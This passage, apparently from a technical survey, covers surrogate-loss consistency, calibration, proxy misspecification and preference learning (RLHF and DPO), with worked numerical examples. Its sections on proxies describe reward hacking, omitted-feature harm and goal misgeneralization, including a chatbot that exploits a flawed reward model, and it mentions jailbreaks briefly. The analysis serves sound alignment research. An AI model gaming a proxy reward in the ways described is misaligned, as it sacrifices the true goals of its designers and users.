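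Other outputs are safe, meaning that every distribution that leads to them has the same most likely class. With four classes at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square, an output (x, y) with positive coordinates is safe when x + 2y and 2x + y both exceed 1. The output (0.5, 0.5) is safe because the class at (1, 1) must have a probability of at least 0.5. The output (0.3, 0.3) isn't safe because it could come from probabilities of 0.65 for the class at (1, 1) and 0.35 for the opposite one, or from 0.30 for that class and 0.35 for each of its neighbours. In this example, safe outputs fill two thirds of the square, and a hallucination can occur only at the exact center.

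Nueve and colleagues prove that every shape has safe regions around its corners, and note that a designer can check whether an output is safe without knowing the label distribution. This check could help decide when to trust a compact classifier, but it assumes that training has brought the output close to its best value. For complicated shapes, describing the safe regions is often computationally hard.

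The surrogate is consistent again if the most likely class is always probable enough. For the six orders, the threshold is 2/3. In the example, if the share of judges who prefer the order A, B, C rises from 60% to 2/3, A and B have the same average rank, and above 2/3 the output is correct.

Combining several small models removes the need for such an assumption, because together they can compare every pair of classes. Finding the smallest suitable collection is a hard covering problem, but greedy selection comes reasonably close. With limited data, the models' comparisons may be inconsistent, for example ranking class 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1.

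### Smooth outputs and approximate calibration

More outputs also make a trained model harder to check. Forecasters call a model calibrated if, among the inputs that receive the same output, the outcomes match that output. By one estimate, achieving this to within ε for a model with d outputs takes on the order of ε^−(d+2) examples. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 would require 1,000 examples for one output and 100 billion for the nine outputs needed to describe ten class probabilities.

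A decision on its own has only one output, but it can't be approximately right, so a tiny change in the data may turn a calibrated decision into a miscalibrated one. In *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) therefore look for a statistic that changes at a limited rate with the label distribution and still determines the best decision. They call the smallest number of outputs such a statistic can have the Lipschitz elicitation complexity.

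They prove that one output is enough if the decisions can be put in a line so that neighbours share a flat border and the borders on either side of a decision stay apart. With three decisions, let a and b measure how far a label distribution in the middle region lies from its two borders. One of their constructions uses the output

u = a/(a + b),

which is 0 at the first border and 1 at the second. The link returns the middle decision between these values. If the borders touched, a and b would both be zero at that point and the output could jump.

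This happens with the distance loss for star ratings. One border is where one star has probability 1/2, the other is where three stars has probability 1/2, and they meet where both do. Moving the probabilities of one, two, and three stars from (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.01, 0.50) changes u from 0 to 1. One output was enough for consistency with this loss, but this construction doesn't make that output smooth. The condition does hold for a cost matrix in the paper that assigns 3 to a prediction one level too low and 1 to a prediction one level too high.

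Calibration of the smooth output only partly carries over to decisions. If calibration is exact, each decision is right for the group of inputs that receive it, because a mixture of distributions that share a best decision has the same best decision. Even a small calibration error can break this guarantee. Suppose the right decision depends on whether the mean outcome is at least 1.5. If the true mean is slightly above 1.5 and a model always outputs slightly below 1.5, the model has almost no calibration error, but its decision is always wrong.

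Finocchiaro and colleagues bound the probability of such mismatches by

Pr(output within t of a border) + (ε + K·C·w)/t, for any t > 0.

Here ε is the calibration error of the output, K limits how fast the statistic changes with the label distribution, C limits how fast the label distribution changes with the output, and w is the spread of outputs that lead to the same decision. If a perfectly calibrated model produces more than one output, K·C is at least 1. The bound is then informative only when the outputs for each decision are clustered in a range much narrower than their distance from the borders. The bound also weights all mismatches equally, although near a border the two decisions have almost the same expected loss.

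## 2020–2026: Proxies that leave out part of the goal

The F1 surrogate loses at most 0.172 of the Jaccard score because a formula connects the two scores. Designers often have no such formula relating what a system optimizes to what they want. For example, a school may care about education but reward test scores. In formal models of this problem, the proxy itself is wrong, so even perfect optimization with unlimited data doesn't remove the error.

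### Optimizing one feature out of two

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. For a content recommender, these might be ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility and a cost function both rise with every attribute, and only states with a low enough cost are feasible. Because resources are limited in this way, raising one attribute can require lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

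If optimization drives the proxy to its maximum and the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute that the proxy rewards, so the proxy could still increase.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimizer lowers y only when raising x requires it.

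| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so x rises without lowering y. After that, each unit of y given up raises x by less than the one before. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would drop to −5.68.

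### When harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least a given utility, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level, then for any proxy, any omitted attribute and any chosen level, optimization eventually pushes true utility below that level, provided the lower bound on the omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Compactness means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce it. In the example, x can never exceed 4.32, so a very low y always means low utility.

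Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the actual lower bounds may be high enough to prevent harm. For example, if the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, maximizing x raises utility to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor. Passing x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so maximizing the proxy does the same kind of damage, but compactness fails.

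Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which it is at that bound is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than at present. In the example, Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), and maximizing the proxy makes things worse only from (3, 3). Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the earlier result already shows that omitted features end at their bounds. But people can argue case by case about whether it holds. For example, a university department can ask whether any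 number of papers would make up for those papers having no significance at all.

None of these results shows how quickly the harm arrives, so it could be far off. It can also be avoided. If the optimizer had to hold y at 3, it would stop at a utility of 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can even reach the best state by holding most attributes fixed and repeatedly updating which ones the proxy includes. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and designers usually use a proxy because measurement is difficult. Designers could instead stop the optimizer when true utility starts to fall, which requires less measurement, but they would still have to detect the fall.

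### Proxies that never reverse a preference

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It defines two reward functions as hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the expected total reward under one function and lower it under the other. If no such switch exists, the functions are unhackable.

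In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, because cleaning the attic half the time has a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 versus 0) but a lower true reward (0.5 versus 1).

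Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the policies include all random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible. But if there are finitely many policies and they don't all behave alike, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

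Consistency neither implies unhackability nor follows from it. The hinge loss is consistent for the 0-1 loss, but the two can rank outputs in opposite orders. If +1 has probability 0.8, the output −0.1 has an expected hinge loss of 1.06 and an error rate of 0.8, while the output 10 has a higher hinge loss, 2.2, but an error rate of only 0.2. The hinge loss is still consistent because the outputs that minimize it give the right decision. Conversely, the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable for a robot that doesn't randomize, yet a robot that maximizes it may leave the kitchen dirty.

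Hackability is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will do damage. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would probably never find.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It is hackable if optimizing it yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlated with shorter commutes under human-like driving, but the correlation broke down when cars were trained to maximize speed.

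A high correlation is not enough to prevent this. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers have a true reward of 1 and half have 0. A learned reward model rates them all correctly, except for one kind that makes up one answer in 10,000, has a true reward of 0 and gets a rating of 2. The model's mean squared error is 0.0004, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.999 with the true rewards. A chatbot that maximizes the rating gives only this rare kind of answer, so its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

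*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between a policy's estimated and true value using two quantities: the reward model's error on its training data and a factor for how far the policy has moved away from those data. In the chatbot example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gap ≤ √(average of w² · mean squared error),

where w is how many times more common the policy makes an answer than it was in the data, and the average is over the data. For the policy that gives only the rare answers, the average of w² is 10,000 and the bound is 2, which is exactly the gap. If training may make no answer more than four times as common as before, the bound falls to 0.04. A chatbot that maximizes the rating under that limit has a true reward of 0.9996.

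The average of w² is 1 plus the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing this divergence, measured over the states and actions that a policy visits. They prove that optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In their experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and a language model, the penalty allowed policies to improve on the base policy.

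The regression surrogates for structured outputs needed no such factor, because when the loss matrix is known, one observed outcome determines the loss of every possible decision. A rating gives the value of only the answer that was rated, so a small average error doesn't limit regret for answers that are rare in the data. The omitted-feature model has no ratings at all, and the value of beauty can't be learned from data on happiness alone.

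### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability a, independently of the others. A capable agent brings about the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe with probability at least v, where v is above q, the proxy must contain at least

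(1/a) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))] bits.

The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank about 1/a of them well. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a million is attainable, a proxy needs about 4 million bits to produce a safe outcome half the time. Random behaviour can be much safer than this agent, since producing a strange outcome usually takes skill.

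Four million bits is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes. But the bound depends on the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which are far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full, unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The basic theorem also assumes that we can't learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's. An extension allows known groups of outcomes to share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Real preferences are more regular than that, so the figure for the coding agent is very uncertain.

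They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if optimization is weak enough. For any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point when a penalty keeps the agent close to its initial behaviour. The theorem requires only that the equally promising starting policies sometimes differ in true value. It doesn't identify the right proxy or penalty.

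### What more optimization does

| Setting | What the designers have | What agrees with the goal | Effect of more optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent surrogate | The correct loss matrix and outcomes from the right distribution | The best decisions, for every label distribution | Target regret tends to zero, though it may rise along the way |
| Inconsistent surrogate | The same | The best decisions, for only some label distributions | Training may settle on a wrong decision |
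| Unhackable proxy | A proxy reward that passes the test against the true reward | The ranking of all policies, apart from ties | True reward never falls, but may stop short of its maximum |
| Omitted features | A proxy for some attributes and no data on the value of the rest | Possibly the direction of improvement near the starting point | True utility may rise at first, then fall as resources move away from what the proxy omits |

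An inconsistent surrogate can also undo a good decision. When no class has a majority, training on the Crammer–Singer loss may turn the right class's lead into a tie. The resulting damage can't exceed the largest difference in the loss matrix, whereas the damage from omitting features is limited only by how low those features can go.

### When training stops short of the optimum

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that trained models almost never reach the optimum of their training objective. In practice, three limits each add some excess loss: the model can't represent the best function, the data are finite, and the optimizer stops early.

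When the target is known, regret bounds largely resolve this point. The three parts add up to the surrogate regret, which limits the target regret. A small enough shortfall from the optimum is therefore harmless, but designers can rarely measure the shortfall because they don't know the lowest achievable loss.

A policy can earn close to the maximum average reward in training and still fail seriously after deployment. Suppose that following a proxy instead of the real goal makes a difference in only 1% of training situations. A policy that follows the proxy then loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, and training may stop there. If such situations are common after deployment, the policy fails often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with near-optimal expected reward can fail this way, but a policy that is near-optimal under minimax regret,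 which measures the worst case instead of the average, cannot.

Maier and colleagues also object that a bound on the excess training loss doesn't carry over to the developers' true goal. It does carry over if the error in the target is small everywhere. If every entry of the loss matrix is within δ of its correct value, a decision with regret R under the wrong matrix has regret of at most R + 2δ under the right one, because each of the two expected losses being compared can be off by δ. When the proxy omits features, there may be no δ small enough to make this bound useful. In the happiness example, the proxy differs from true utility by y, and this difference can be as large as the lower bound on y allows. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

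Whether optimization then becomes harmful may depend on how common extreme errors are. Maier and colleagues cite results by El-Mhamdi and others for particular families of distributions. In these, selecting for a high proxy score keeps helping if very large errors in the proxy are rarer than very large values of the true goal, but can do harm if such errors are more common. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its proxies leave so much unconstrained, and they call for a limit on optimization. Their argument for that default is informal, because no one can measure how often a proxy errs about a goal that can't be written down. For the same reason, they note, developers can't calculate the limit in advance.

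## From 2023: Training language models on preference comparisons

Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they often ask people which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a fixed copy of the starting model.

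The reward model's loss for one comparison is the logistic loss of a score difference:

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)))).

This is a convex surrogate for the 0-1 loss. The link maps the scores to a prediction that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response, so the expected 0-1 loss is the rate at which the scores order pairs wrongly.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model itself supplies the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that would be best for a given reward. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

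h(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in score differences. DPO minimizes the same logistic loss with h in place of r, so it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

DPO scores a response by how much training changes its probability relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to produce the worse of two responses as the better one, and training reduces this factor to 10. The pair now counts as correctly ordered, although the model still favours the worse response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, add that both responses can lose probability while their order improves, so accuracy on this target doesn't guarantee better answers.

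Reversing the order of the probabilities can be much harder. For long responses, the reference model might make the worse one e⁵⁰ times as likely as the better one. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007 before the better response became more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reversed the order when the reference model favoured the worse response. Many models of the time ranked pairs 19 to 59 percentage points less accurately than perfect optimization would have allowed.

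### What the logistic loss recovers

If a share q of annotators prefer one response to another, the score difference that minimizes the expected loss is again the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 assumes that these log-odds are differences in a true reward r\*. A reward gap of 1 then means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-reward response, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. If this assumption holds and the model can represent r\*, minimizing the loss recovers r\* up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

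Wills and colleagues show that if the predictor can be any function of the prompt and both responses, the regret in the rate of wrongly ordered pairs is at most √(2 · surrogate regret), even when training does not fully minimize the surrogate loss. Ties count as half an error. This is essentially the two-class bound for the logistic loss.

The scores can also have a simple meaning without any hidden reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) assumes that the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison are independent given the prompt. The best score for a response is then the log of the ratio of its frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among rejected ones. A response that makes up 3% of preferred responses and 1% of rejected ones gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

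The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than a consistent order of preference. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, and 73% prefer 2 to 3. Under the model, 88% should then prefer 1 to 3. If only 80% do, no scores fit all three pairs. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding the log-odds of preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, which here gives 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 instead of zero. The average square of this sum over random triples is zero exactly when the model holds. The lowest surrogate regret that any scores can reach is at most 1/24 of that average. If the true and predicted probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, the lowest regret is also at least a fixed fraction of the average, however large the network is.

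This unavoidable regret is in the logistic loss, and the scores may still put the responses in the right order. The best scores do so for the three responses in this example, but they did not for the earlier judges of A, B and C.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

DPO can go wrong even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because a network can't produce every set of probabilities. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely.

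Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO then matches their reward gap of 1, which requires θ = 0.1 when β = 10. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one, from 33% to 30%, and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.97. The scores imply that 88% of annotators prefer the first response to the second, but only 27% do.

More comparisons in the same proportions would not help, but θ would move in the right direction if annotators compared all three pairs equally often. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant of DPO with extra variables that let the scores vary more freely, and it predicted held-out preferences better than DPO did.

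### Pairs that the model can barely separate

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a negative result about H-consistency bounds, which limit target regret by surrogate regret within a hypothesis set H. Their theorem has three conditions:

- For any pair of responses, some function in H orders them correctly.
- H contains the function that scores everything zero.
- For every ε > 0, there is a pair of responses whose scores no function in H can separate by ε or more.

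If an inequality of the form "target regret ≤ f(surrogate regret)" holds for every function in H and every distribution, where f is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, then f is at least 1 everywhere. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the inequality provides no information.

The proof uses a data set with a single pair, for which annotators always prefer the same response.

1. Choose a pair whose scores can't differ by more than ε = 0.01. Some function in H orders it correctly, so the lowest error rate is 0.
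2. The zero function has a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.693. No function in H has a loss below log(1 + exp(−0.01)), or 0.688, so the zero function's surrogate regret is at most 0.005.
3. Mohri and Zhong break ties in favour of the first response, and here annotators prefer the second. The zero function therefore has an error rate of 1.
4. As ε shrinks, the surrogate regret tends to zero while the error rate stays at 1.

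The main result doesn't depend on how ties are counted. Some function in H orders the pair wrongly, by at most ε, and with the logistic loss its surrogate regret is at most ε. Using that function instead of the zero function gives an error rate of 1 under any rule for ties. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives an earlier version of the theorem for positive and negative examples that counts ties as half an error, which weakens the conclusion from 1 to 1/2.

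The surrogate regret vanishes, while the loss stays near 0.69. Mohri and Zhong also write that minimizing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, which is wrong for the logistic loss. Every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.01 limits the error rate to 1.4%.

The result also describes the worst case over distributions, since the pair changes as ε shrinks. For any fixed pair, a small enough surrogate regret guarantees the right order.

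How far the theorem applies to language models is less clear than Mohri and Zhong suggest. They argue that networks meet the third condition because they are continuous functions. But the condition fails if a model can multiply its scores by any constant, because the gap between the scores of any pair it can order can then be made arbitrarily large. The 2023 paper assumes bounded weights, which rules out such scaling. Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the DPO loss to zero removes all ordering errors when there are finitely many pairs, the preferences don't conflict and the model can scale its scores. Fine-tuning usually stops long before scores grow without limit, so near-identical responses may still be a problem in practice.

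### Requiring a margin

Their repair is to subtract a margin γ from the score difference before applying the loss φ. The model then has to put the preferred response well ahead. A wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least φ(−γ), which leads to the bound

target regret ≤ surrogate regret/φ(−γ) + A,

when the minimizability gaps are zero. Here A is the lowest achievable shifted loss, averaged over pairs and divided by φ(−γ), minus the lowest achievable error rate.

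For the pair in the proof, A is nearly 1. It is 0.99 when γ = 1 and the scores differ by at most 0.01, so the bound still allows almost any error rate. The negative theorem also covers the shifted loss, because that loss is still a continuous, non-increasing function of the score difference. Mohri and Zhong's claim that a margin is necessary for consistency seems too strong, since the same argument with γ = 0 gives a similar bound for ordinary DPO. The bound is informative when annotators agree and the model can separate the scores of their choices widely from those of the alternatives. If annotators split evenly on every pair, A is at least 0.5 for any convex loss, however large the model is.

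A fixed margin also forces the model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to a distance between the two responses, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They call this method structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO). Their theorem is about a version that divides each pair's loss by φ(−margin), but the SA-DPO objective omits this division, so the guarantee doesn't quite apply to it.

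*Ranking with Abstention* instead changes the target by letting the system decline, for a fixed penalty, to rank two inputs that are closer than some threshold. The paper proves useful bounds for models with bounded weights. This approach suits designers who don't mind which of two very similar inputs comes first.

Margins are a problem for a model with limited capacity. If score differences can't exceed 1 and the margin is 2, then even a model that can order every pair correctly has an A of at least 0.62 for the logistic loss. For the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − v)³, A can be as low as 0.30. Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses that rise more steeply for wrong answers are better for limited models. But they compare upper bounds rather than error rates, and by the same formula a higher power would always look better. Steeper losses also give more weight to mislabelled pairs.

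### What the experiments test

Mohri and Zhong tested this ordering of losses on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. They used a margin of 1 and a small set of trainable weights, probably on Llama-3-8B, the model in their other controlled test. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO, a squared loss, and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They don't specify whether they measured accuracy on held-out pairs. People often disagree about such responses, so 99.7% is more likely a measure of the model's fit to its training data than of its accuracy on new judgments.

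The next comparison included SimPO, an existing method with a fixed margin and no reference model. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a data set of AI-generated feedback. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. SA-DPO's margin averaged 0.7, the same as SimPO's. The table gives the share of test pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over five runs.

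| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, hardest 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO did best in every row. Its largest gain was on the hardest pairs, which Mohri and Zhong describe as the most ambiguous. If those pairs belong to the more similar half, then by these figures SA-DPO did no better than DPO on the rest of that half.

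The cause of the gains is uncertain. In a test on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO's relaxed margin. But standard DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO separated the pairs more widely, by about 6.3 compared with 1.7 for DPO. The two objectives are almost the same for such similar responses, so different training settings may explain the result.

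Mohri and Zhong also generated answers to 200 prompts with the Qwen models. PairRM, a model that compares responses, preferred SA-DPO's answers over DPO's 58.5% of the time. With one comparison per prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%. These experiments are evidence that adding margins to DPO is useful for models of this size. They don't test the negative theorem, which would require showing that a model close to the lowest achievable loss still orders many pairs wrongly. They also don't show whether people prefer the answers.

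### When annotators disagree

RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) also proves that these scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a ranking by wins. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well RLHF serves users on average. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter, here called b, sets how reliably users choose the response they value more. If the policy can take any form, DPO gives the same result as RLHF.

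Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison doesn't show how strongly a user prefers one response to another. Let b = 5, and suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost 50–50. A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal this if each came from a different user.

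Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. For b = 5, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when there are many responses. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF's distortion is higher, but at most 6.4.

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b when there is a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model. Suppose 3% of users assign B a utility of 1 and the other responses 0, while the remaining 97% assign 1 to C, 0.2 to A and 0 to B. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons, and A beats C in 3.2%. If nearly every comparison is between C and either A or B, B therefore gets a higher score than A. This is harmless if the model can produce C. But if the reference model almost never produces C and the policy must stay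 close to it, RLHF moves probability from A to B, even though 71% of users would choose A over B and A's average utility is more than six times B's. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, fits the same kind of scores to users' votes, so its rankings can also depend on which models it pairs.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that no scores can fit such preferences. The logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The best ranking gets 44% of comparisons wrong, while predicting the majority choice for each pair separately gets 33% wrong.

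### Dropping the single score

A model that takes both responses as input can represent cycles, and the logistic loss is consistent for such a model if it can represent any function. But predicting comparisons doesn't determine which response to produce. In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Without a penalty, it would produce each response in the cycle a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level, about 2.5 for b = 5, even when the policy must stay close to the reference model.

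*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range can indicate that annotators used different criteria. In experiments, estimating a range made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safety training.

Whether a method has failed depends on what its designers wanted. For the judges of A, B and C, Nash learning picks A, which a majority prefers to either alternative, while RLHF picks B. RLHF has failed if the designers wanted the majority's choice, but not if they wanted the Borda winner. Consistency theory can show which of these targets is reached by minimizing a given loss, but choosing between them means deciding how to weigh some people's preferences against others'. Designers who want the highest average utility also need to know how strongly people hold their preferences.
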